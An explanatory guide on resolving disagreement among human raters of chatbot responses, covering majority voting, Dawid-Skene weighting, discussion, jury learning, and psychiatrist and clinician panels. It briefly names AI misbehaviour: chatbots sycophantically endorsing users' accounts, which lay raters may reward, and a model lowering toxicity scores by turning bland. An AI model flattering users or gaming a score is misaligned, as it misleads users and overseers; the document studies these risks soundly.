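When raters choose different responses, a developer can combine their labels, ask the raters to discuss their choices, bring in another judge or keep the disagreement in the data. Which is best depends on why the raters disagree. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) group the causes by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotator. The developer also has to group them by how each should be handled.

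### Finding the cause

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who gambles. Response A advises against it, response B suggests a small loan with conditions, and five raters split three to two. The split could come from a rater overlooking an arithmetic mistake in B, from guidelines that don't specify whether a model should recommend a decision at all, or from some raters not knowing how the law treats such a loan. It's also possible that all five read carefully and still differ about what people owe their families.

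| Cause | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Show the item to the same raters again, without the other answers | Use the corrected label and keep the original on file |
| Unclear guideline | Ask each rater which rule decided the answer, clarify that rule, and try it on new items | Publish the new rule and relabel the items it affects |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the missing fact, or ask people who know the subject | Add the source to the item or send such items to qualified raters |
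| Different values | See whether the split survives the other tests, and whether the same raters take the same side on similar items | Keep the spread of ratings, or have a named person set a policy |

Raters can help identify why they disagree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowdworkers judge either whether a product review was sarcastic or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers who expected disagreement could choose from six causes: a fuzzy definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail, a need for expertise, or personal taste. In the task about places, 49% of workers chose missing context, compared with 4% in the sarcasm task. Choosing from a similar list would take a rater a few seconds per item.

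The workers were worse at predicting which items would divide people. They were right 61% of the time in the task about places, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than chance in the sarcasm task. A programme that collects one rating per item therefore can't rely on raters to flag contested items.

A pilot can expose unclear guidelines before the main work starts. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 examples to find ambiguities and missing rules, revised the guidelines, then had five people label each item independently. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. The researchers take this as a sign that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements, but it is weak evidence. Raters who read an ambiguous rule in two ways will split three to two or four to one, and almost never give five different labels.

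Disagreement sometimes depends on which raters are grouped together. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. One group of three reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.753 and 0.693 on two batches. Another group, with one of the same members, reached only 0.280 and 0.218 under the same guidelines. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to who was in each group. Another trio's alpha ranged from 0.324 to 0.544, so the items or the timing probably mattered too. Rotating raters through different groups makes this pattern visible, and a manager who finds it should compare the raters' standards before rewriting the guidelines.

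Differences in values are the hardest to establish, because a vague rule produces similar data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that people labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of 950 disputed test posts, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". If three raters had labelled posts at random, this would have been true of only 25% of their disagreements. The paper interprets this as a difference in people's thresholds for severity. That is plausible, but raters who agreed about severity would also split this way if they had no clear definition of hate speech. Clarifying the definition and relabelling a sample would help distinguish the two explanations.

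### Counting votes

A majority vote gives each item the label that most raters chose. It takes little effort, anyone can check it, and it removes independent mistakes well, but it discards how close the vote was. If the developer trains on every label, a 70–30 split in favour of the more cautious response produces only a limited gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. With only the majority labels, no label favours the bolder response, and the gap keeps growing until something else in the training limits it.

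Majority labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis of a system that detects toxic comments. The system had a ROC AUC, the probability of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, of 0.95. The score fell to 0.73 when the analysis took account of people outside the majority. Random guessing would score 0.5.

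### Weighting raters by their skill

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight raters by skill without any gold items. As Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) explain in *MicroTalk*, the method estimates $P_w(r \mid a)$, the probability that rater $w$ answers $r$ when the right answer is $a$. A common way to run it has four steps:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at the right answer to each item.
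2. For each rater, calculate how often they gave each label to items with each guessed answer.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is for each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, until the results stop changing.

The calculation in the third step is

$$P(a \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) \propto P(a)\prod_{w} P_w(r_w \mid a)$$

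Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses response A, two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B, and both responses are equally likely to be better. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better, so A is better with a probability of 80%. If votes are weighted by log-odds, the strong rater's weight is 2.20 and the other two raters' combined weight is 0.81. The weighted vote therefore always follows the strong rater and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

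The method finds the strong rater by looking at who agrees with whom. If raters $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and err independently on two-way choices, the rate $g_{ij}$ at which they agree satisfies

$$2g_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

The strong rater agrees with each of the other two raters on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes the strong rater and 0.04 for the remaining pair. This gives $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $p_1$ is 0.9.

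This calculation fails when raters copy each other. If one of the weaker raters copies the other on every item, the two always agree, and the same equations estimate their accuracy at 100% and the strong rater's at 58%. The weighted vote then follows the pair and is right only 60% of the time. Copying on half the items is enough to reverse the ranking, with estimates of 86% for each weaker rater and 61% for the strong one. The weighted vote is then right about 70% of the time, which is worse than using the strong rater alone.

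The estimates can also be unstable when raters are weak. With 1,000 shared items, an agreement rate of 52% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 50%, and the equation would then have no solution. Gold items give a direct estimate of each rater's accuracy, which a developer can use to check or replace the weights.

Drapeau and colleagues point out that if a large majority of raters gets a difficult item wrong, the method will probably produce the wrong answer, and hiring more raters won't help.

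### Letting raters argue

Drapeau and colleagues tested whether argument could help in such cases. They chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had often misjudged and asked whether each showed that a person had lived in a place. The rules were unintuitive. For example, working in a city did not count as living there, but holding national office in a country did.

Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. Others also wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answers. They were right 71% of the time, up from 66% before they changed any answers. Having to explain an answer may therefore have produced much of the gain.

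The full MicroTalk system also kept only workers whose justifications scored as relatively complex on a readability formula. At the same cost, its combined answers were right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for votes weighted by estimated skill and 58% for a simple majority. However, the correct answer was "yes" for all 20 sentences, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their accuracy.

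In an early prototype, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from the right answer as sound arguments moved towards it. Workers changed 46% of their answers when the researchers wrote the arguments and 20% when other workers did, but the changes were no more likely to be correct with the researchers' arguments. Discussion also takes time. The median worker needed 25 minutes for the 20 sentences with MicroTalk and 15 minutes without it.

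*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) let workers debate in real time over several turns, whereas MicroTalk's workers never talked to each other directly. Individual accuracy on a task like MicroTalk's rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier argument systems. On a task based on the word-association game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. These gains are large, but they came on tasks where someone can demonstrate the answer by pointing to a rule or a clue. Raters can similarly check a date in a chatbot's response, but they have no such way to settle a disagreement about the response's warmth.

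### When discussion does not settle the matter

Schaekermann and colleagues had workers discuss disputed labels without requiring them to agree. Workers first labelled items alone. The software then formed groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed item, and the members discussed it by text under pseudonyms in two rounds. Each person then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable" as a final answer. The software also added extra items to everyone's later sessions so that workers could not reduce their workload by guessing the popular answer at the start. GlobalLogic-style consensus meetings, where the more domineering rater reportedly prevailed, have none of these protections.

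Discussion could improve accuracy but did not resolve every item. The odds of resolving a disagreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in the group attributed it to personal taste as when nobody did. Fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence also made resolution less likely. However, workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called an item subjective because they had failed to agree.

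Groups were also less likely to reach agreement when members contributed equally to the conversation. In the groups that did agree, one well-informed person may have explained the answer to the others, or one talkative person may have worn them down. The bonus may also have encouraged convergence, because Schaekermann's team paid the $0.50 only if every member of a group gave the correct answer, so a member who was right had to persuade any who disagreed.

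A programme can also give the same item to several separate groups, as Navajas did with a live audience. If four out of five groups independently reach the same answer, their agreement is better evidence than one group of 15 could provide.

### Sending splits to another judge

Asking a third rater to settle a disagreement is simpler than organising a discussion. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently. They disagree on 42% of items. If a third rater with the same accuracy judges only those items, the final labels are right 78% of the time. This matches the accuracy of a majority vote among three raters on every item, but needs an average of 2.42 ratings per item instead of 3. If the third rater is right 90% of the time, the final accuracy rises to 87%.

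However, such a judge never sees the 9% of items that both raters got wrong. If one rater copies the other on a third of the items, that share rises to 16%, and final accuracy with the better judge falls to 81%. So it is worth also sending the judge a random sample of the agreed items, without revealing which ones these are or who gave which answer.

### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method is meant to let experts benefit from each other's reasons without the pressure of a meeting. As Schaekermann and colleagues describe it, experts answer a questionnaire and justify their answers. A facilitator sends back a summary with irrelevant material removed, and the experts reconsider their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until everyone agrees. The experts remain anonymous and never interact directly.

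Anonymity should reduce normative influence but not informational influence, which was enough to make the estimates of Lorenz's students converge. A Delphi round that circulates only the average or the vote count risks the same convergence. Circulating reasons lets people check them, although MicroTalk's workers also followed bad reasons. The facilitator also has considerable influence, since a summary that leaves out a minority's best argument makes the minority look weaker.

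None of these studies tests Delphi rounds on preference labels, and convergence alone cannot show that the rounds work. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting disagreements led people to align their opinions, for reasons ranging from genuine consensus to appeasement.

A programme could use a design like that of Schaekermann's team to test whether raters change their answers because of others' reasons or because they are outnumbered. Besides the main discussion groups, 24 workers reconsidered their answers with no new information, and 26 saw how others had voted but could not discuss the item. If raters who see only the votes change as many answers as raters who see reasons, they are probably deferring to the majority.

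### Keeping the disagreement in the data

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to store the share of raters who chose each label, known as a soft label. A soft label of 60% "toxic" records how divided the raters were but not which raters chose which label. A rater-specific model keeps that information too, because it processes the text once and then predicts each rater's label separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran built models of this kind in 2022. According to Gordon and colleagues, modelling raters individually can also improve predictions of the majority label and estimates of its uncertainty.

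Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues developed for toxic comments, makes decisions by predicting individual raters' scores. A developer first specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws matching people from the original raters, predicts how each would score a new comment, and averages their scores. The median of these averages is the verdict. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

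Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries. The share of non-white people on their juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The verdict changed on 14% of comments. The system's average error in predicting an individual juror's score was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one answer for everyone.

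The changed verdicts show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone still has to decide who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues see it as an advantage that this decision becomes explicit, since people who use a majority vote make the same kind of decision without noticing. A jury that gives many seats to a group that is rare in the dataset also risks relying heavily on predictions about only a few raters.

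### More than one acceptable response

Asking raters to choose one response can create disagreement between raters who would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. One example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers.

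At least two responses won majority support on 79% of prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards responses that people endorse. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore shows that participants were fairly lenient, not that they endorsed particular responses because of their cultural or regional backgrounds, although their written reasons suggest that some did.

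When a single winner was chosen for each prompt, response A won 57 prompts and response B won 36, even though B received more acceptances overall. But 41% of prompts had a tie for first place, so the rule for breaking ties may have created part of A's lead. A Bradley-Terry reward model also would not discard the runner-up, since it scores every response and can give two responses nearly equal scores. Chua's team did not train a model, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown. In practice, it makes sense to ask whether each response is acceptable before asking which is better, because disagreement over the better one is less serious when both are acceptable.

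### What different treatments do to a trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on the same ratings while handling disagreements between raters in different ways. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 prompt-response pairs on gender-related subjects. Each pair received about three ratings on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters of the same pair disagreed in about 85% of cases.

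The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used direct preference optimisation to train seven small and medium-sized models on each version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round to the nearest point | −0.229 |
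| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did, and averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, but averaging also removes the disagreement. The results may have more to do with majority voting on a five-point scale. Ratings of 2, 4 and 5 have no majority, so the tie-break could pick the 2, whereas their average rounds to 4. Such ties are common with only about three raters per item, which would explain why a majority vote did little better than one random rater.

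The result for unanimous items was probably poor because raters gave identical ratings to only about 15% of pairs, which leaves roughly 260 for training. A fairer test would give every method the same number of examples.

A model could lower its toxicity score by becoming blander than any of the raters would have liked, so a larger fall in toxicity does not necessarily mean a closer match to what raters wanted. The toxicity scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

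Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from particular groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. But agreement within each group was low, with an alpha of 0.38 among both women and men, so a rater's gender is a poor guide to how that rater judges.

### The case for a single verdict

Some disagreements between raters have to be settled with a single answer. If a response gives the wrong date and 40% of raters fail to notice, training on their labels only adds noise. Gold items also need a single answer, and a moderator has to either remove a comment or leave it up.

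Even where raters' values differ, a single rule has advantages. Users who ask the same question get similar treatment, raters know what to apply, and people who object to the rule know what to challenge. If a developer publishes a policy on advice about family loans, someone has to defend it. A model trained on a 60–40 split among anonymous raters also tends to favour one side, without anyone having decided that it should.

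Developers who keep all the labels still have to choose how to settle disagreements. A single reward model gives each response one score, and training favours the higher-scoring response, so a minority's view may disappear from the model's behaviour even though it remains in the data. To preserve that view in the model's behaviour, a developer has to act on it, for example by training the model to present both positions or to ask what the user values.

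It is better for a named person to be accountable for settling a disagreement between raters. That person looks at how the raters split and why, writes the rule, and records the reasons. A majority vote among whichever raters were available that day is consistent, but nobody chose it as a policy.

### A procedure for split ratings

The following order puts the cheap checks first and keeps the original evidence intact:

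1. Have at least two raters judge the item alone. Save each answer, along with the rater's confidence and reason, before anyone sees another answer. Nobody should be able to overwrite these records.
2. If the raters disagree, show each of them the item again without the other answers. Include some items on which they agreed, so that a second viewing does not reveal that there was a dispute.
3. If the split remains, ask each rater which rule or fact decided the answer. Send unclear rules to whoever maintains the guidelines, and send missing facts to a qualified rater. Specialists may still disagree on principle, so their answers should go through the same steps.
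4. If the raters agree on the rules and facts but weigh the evidence differently, let them exchange written reasons anonymously, without a vote count. Each then gives a private final answer, with "irresolvable" as an option.
5. If the item has a checkable answer and the raters still differ, ask a judge who has not seen their names. If the split reflects values, keep the individual ratings and ask the person responsible for the model's policy whether it needs a single rule.
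6. Store the first answers, the final answers and the method that produced the label. Use gold items to compare accuracy before and after discussion, and drop the discussion step if it raises agreement without raising accuracy.

Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. At that rate, two raters would disagree on 270 of 1,000 comparisons, and these would go beyond the first step. A programme that can't examine them all can take a random 50, find the most common cause of disagreement and fix that first.

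## Running a panel of experts

Sending a disputed item to specialists helps when they know something the other raters don't. It helps less when the specialists hold different standards, because they then disagree with each other too, and the developer pays more for their ratings. Much of the recent evidence comes from mental health, where clinicians have to judge whether a chatbot's reply would help or harm someone they can't see.

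### What experts notice

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared trained and untrained raters of emotional support. GPT-5.6 wrote replies to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, using its default style or responding as a friend or a therapist. Raters marked whether a response soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame. Two people from a university's counselling programme rated 60 responses. Another 94 people, recruited on Prolific, rated those 60 and 30 more.

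The majority of lay raters found 60% of the instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (18 of 30), and 86% of the instances of soothing. Lay raters judged the three styles about equally helpful, although two AI judges found more endorsement in the friend's replies than in the therapist's. Uncritical endorsement is a form of sycophancy, so a programme that relies on lay raters may reward it without anyone noticing.

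The trained raters' advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. The 60% comes from only 30 instances, so its 95% interval runs from 42% to 75%. The count also leaves out every case on which the trained raters disagreed, and they disagreed most about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The average lay score for endorsement matched the average trained score about as well as the trained raters matched one another, at 0.41.

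Experts are sometimes the wrong people to ask. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared about 3,000 expert ratings of empathy with a similar number from crowdworkers on 200 conversations. The crowdworkers' average agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with each other, but there was some evidence that the crowdworkers came closer to how much empathy the people seeking support had felt. Ordinary raters may therefore be the better choice for judging whether users feel understood, while clinicians are the right people to judge whether a reply reinforces a delusion.

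### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well psychiatrists agree about chatbot replies. They chose three certified psychiatrists who had trained in the United States, here called A, B and C. A had 4 years of clinical experience and specialised in children and adolescents, B had 13 years and specialised in adults, and C had 8 years, specialised in both and also worked from a cultural approach to psychiatry. They wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and substance use, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

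In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists reviewed the scales, discussed what each point meant, rated practice examples and talked through their differences. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them. The rubric had eight scales: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability. The boundaries scale covered how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system and when it advised professional help. Every scale ran from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description for each point.

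Agreement was poor, with a single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.269 for all scales pooled. On individual scales, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled ICC to 0.525. Krippendorff's alpha was negative on four scales, but clearly so only for boundaries, at −0.203. The other three values were so close to zero that chance could explain the sign.

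The researchers also measured the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.60 points for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts disagree most where the stakes are highest. This is plausible, but the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Its p-value of 0.022 also overstates the evidence, because it compares two categories near opposite ends of a list of ten. And since the distances are averaged across all eight scales, the psychiatrists may have disagreed more about empathy or disclaimers than about danger.

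After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A, whose scores averaged 4.19, first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was lenient if it couldn't. B averaged 3.76 and cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not try again. C averaged 3.64, stressed the user's cultural context, and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits.

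Jafari and colleagues argue that these are coherent clinical philosophies, each defensible in psychiatric practice. On this view, averaging produces a standard that no psychiatrist holds, and longer calibration would only make the raters conform. Discussion can't uncover the right answer either, because there may not be one; as B said, no objective test exists for a good response.

### Other explanations for the disagreement

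The boundaries scale is the main evidence for clashing philosophies. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A used 3, 4 and 5 and averaged 3.82. A constant difference in severity is enough to produce the negative alpha, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. If A had given every response a 4 and C every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any response above another. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4, hardly more than C's 92% overall. The small but positive ICC also means that the three psychiatrists' rankings agreed slightly.

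The wording of the scale helps explain the gap. A score of 2 meant the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. The scale didn't cover a response that lacked a disclaimer but stayed within its role and referred the user to a doctor. C told the interviewers that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI. For A, it was enough that the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

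The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more on two yes-or-no questions: whether the response says it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help when the user needs it. A and C would still disagree about whether every reply needs the reminder, which is a real difference in values. But a developer can settle that with a policy, without asking psychiatrists to score 360 responses.

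In the published rubric, a 5 on either harm scale means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest scores on both scales, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, so by the rubric C found the responses the safest. Jafari and colleagues read high scores as more harm, and conclude that C found the responses more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. The rubric's direction is also more plausible, because all three psychiatrists averaged above 3.9 on both scales. If high scores meant more harm, all three would have considered the typical reply seriously dangerous.

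When average scores are high, the responses' scores can't differ much, which lowers the ICC just as it lowered alpha for the most uniform chatbots in Sterna's study. On severity of harm, the psychiatrists' scores were about 0.48 points from their mean, slightly closer than the 0.52 across all scales. Yet the ICC for severity was 0.186, the third lowest of the eight. A sample with more clearly dangerous replies would test the psychiatrists better.

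With only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, the effect of the philosophy on the ratings can't be separated from that of the person's habits. The interviews also took place after the ratings and were meant to explain them, and people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's swapped answers showed. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists for each philosophy, have them describe it before they start rating, and check whether those who share a philosophy agree more with each other. Some of the disagreement may also come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently, which the study could not measure because none of them rated the same response twice.

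The study is good evidence that specialist training, a short calibration session and a detailed rubric do not guarantee agreement. Testing the claim that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement would require a study with better scales and more raters.

### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on one of the subjects that divided the psychiatrists. The study tested VERA-MH, a safety benchmark from Spring Health, the mental health company that employs both the researchers and the raters. Two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists rated 90 simulated conversations, with one psychologist and two of the others rating each. The rating form had 30 items about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal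 thoughts. After training and calibration, the raters' alpha was 0.77.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports much lower agreement in an earlier round, when clinicians matched one another on 48% of ratings of how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% of ratings of whether it then acted appropriately. The conversations, the rubric and the raters' preparation may all have differed between the rounds, so the improvement has no single clear cause. The later conversations also covered users ranging from no suicide risk to immediate risk, which gave the clinicians many real differences to agree on.

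The VERA-MH rubric also settles the question A and C disagreed on. It rates a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI as "suboptimal", with low potential for harm. The clinicians only had to apply this decision. Their high alpha therefore shows that experts can consistently apply a shared policy on suicide risk, but not that they would have written the same policy.

### Missing information

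HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, has a much larger set of expert judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether a response met a particular criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate.

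Differences in severity mattered far more among the three psychiatrists. Narrow yes-or-no criteria probably leave less room for such differences than a five-point scale for empathy. However, this result doesn't rule out clashing philosophies, since a philosophy could make a physician stricter about some cases and more lenient about others.

For some of the prompts, other physicians had separately classified the reasons for uncertainty. The most useful result is that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, but on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain. That is almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Psychiatrist B described the same difficulty, saying that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply and may imagine different people.

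A developer can reduce this kind of disagreement by adding the missing facts to prompts, such as the user's age, medical history and access to care. If real users often leave those facts out, it is better to ask raters whether the chatbot should have requested them. But the classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better prompts.

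Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in decisions to the individual case and describe most of the limit on agreement as structural. But their statistical model had no separate term for the case, so this share includes differences in quality that both physicians agreed on and does not measure how much of the variation comes from disagreement.

### Low agreement in a useful panel

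In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 Japanese-language sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years' experience, and some were coauthors of the study. The researchers held no calibration exercise because formal training on the scales they had adapted takes about 40 hours and because they wanted an average of separate professional judgments.

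On four of the five scales, the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26. On the fifth, which concerns how a counsellor responds when the client argues against change, it was 0.03. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had almost no such responses to judge.

Kiuchi and colleagues report averaged ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for the four better scales. These match the Spearman-Brown values for 15 raters, but each session had only eight to ten. With nine raters, the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. The researchers caution that the averaged figures do not directly measure the reliability of the session averages.

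Even so, the panel could tell two versions of the counsellor apart. The experts rated the same model's overall quality 0.80 points higher (95% interval 0.44 to 1.16) when it followed a structured prompt instead of a minimal one. Each expert who rated a client's sessions saw both versions, so differences in how severely the experts rated cancelled out. Ratings that are too unreliable to judge one session can still support a comparison between systems.

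### Why agreement figures from different panels can't be ranked

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. That looks far better than the figures for the psychiatrists and the counselling panel discussed earlier.

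| Panel | Who rated | What they rated | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 responses on five-point scales | Single-rater ICC of 0.269 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | 15 counselling experts, 8–10 per session | 18 sessions on five-point scales | Single-rater ICC of 0.20–0.26 on four of five scales |
| Chi and colleagues | 2 trained raters | 60 responses, presence and strength of behaviours | Weighted kappa of 0.40–0.80 |
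| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 90 conversations in four categories | Alpha of 0.77 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually 2 per case | 29,511 cases, criterion met or not met | No disagreement on 77.5% of cases |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | More than 1,800 responses, desirable or not | 71–77% agreement |

The last column mixes raw percentages with coefficients that correct for chance agreement. If OpenAI's clinicians called half of the responses desirable, agreement of 71–77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but does not report the share of responses they called desirable.

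Correcting for chance also lowers the HealthBench figure. Physicians there decided that a response met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%, and 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. The benchmark's creators reported agreement of 55–75%, which is entirely below the overall figure of 77.5%, so even these two analyses of the same physicians must have calculated agreement differently.

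An intraclass correlation (ICC) depends on the responses as well as the raters, so converting every result to an ICC would not make panels comparable. If raters' disagreements have a variance of 0.5 and the quality of the responses has a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.67. If the same raters score a set of more similar responses, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.17. To compare two panels' reliability, a developer has to give both the same responses and the same rating form.

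### Rank and reputation

A senior expert may sway a panel through better judgment, or because the others don't want to contradict them. The evidence from Bentley's clinicians is ambiguous. In 113 cases, two raters agreed and the third did not. The psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of these cases, compared with the roughly 38 expected if each rater were equally likely to dissent.

The clinicians rated independently, so they were not deferring to a psychologist's answer they could see. The psychologists' judgments may simply have been more typical. The counsellors and therapists may also have adopted the psychologists' standard during calibration, since they had trained beforehand and received feedback between batches. Having everyone rate some conversations before the training would help distinguish these explanations. The study's labels also reflected rank, because the researchers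 used the psychologist's rating as a separate expert standard and to decide the one case in which all three raters differed.

None of the panels in the table tested whether junior experts defer to senior ones. Medical consensus panels and grant committees are natural places to study this, but the findings would apply only in part, because their members usually discuss cases together, often know each other's reputations, and share responsibility for one decision. A clinician who rates alone at home may not know who else is on the panel. The findings would apply more closely to calibration meetings and calls to settle disputes, where a head of department and a recent graduate may have to argue over the same response.

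If seniority reflects skill, hiding everyone's rank removes useful information. In Mahmoodi's experiments, pairs did worse because they gave nearly equal weight to partners of unequal skill. A programme can measure the effect of rank by showing experts a colleague's rating and reason, attributed at random to a senior or a junior clinician. If experts change their answers more often for the senior name, they are responding to rank, because the rating and reason are the same. The programme can then use gold items to check whether seniority predicts accuracy on this task.

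### Setting up the panel

The size of the panel depends on what the developer wants to measure. At the psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269, the developer would need to average ratings from 11 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.80. On the boundaries scale, it would need 42. Splitting that scale into two factual questions costs much less than hiring that many experts, and a generalist could answer at least the question of whether the response says it comes from an AI. A pilot in which several experts rate the same varied set of responses can show which scales need rewording, which need more raters, and which work with one expert and occasional checks.

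To learn how professional opinion varies, the panel needs at least two or three people from each main approach. Adding more psychiatrists gives a better estimate of the average psychiatrist's view, but it can't show whose standard a chatbot should follow. Patients and carers may have yet another standard.

Experts should record a private rating before any discussion, for the same reason as other raters. With each rating, they should write a sentence on what decided the score, rather than explain it in an interview months later. A comment such as "no statement that this is an AI" would have shown the difference between A and C within the first few responses. Written comments can also reveal faults in the material, as when Kiuchi's experts described the simulated clients as compliant and repetitive. If the experts then exchange reasons, they can do so anonymously, as in the Delphi method.

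The developer should publish the minority view along with the result. Suppose three psychiatrists score one response 5, 5 and 1 for severity of harm, and another 4, 4 and 3. Both average 3.67, but the psychiatrist who gave the 1 thinks the first response could lead to death or irreversible harm. Someone has to read that psychiatrist's reason before the model is released. Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious model behaviour.

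A useful minority report states how many experts took each side, their reasons, the standard each side applied, and who made the final decision. Without such a record, a warning is easy to overlook. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

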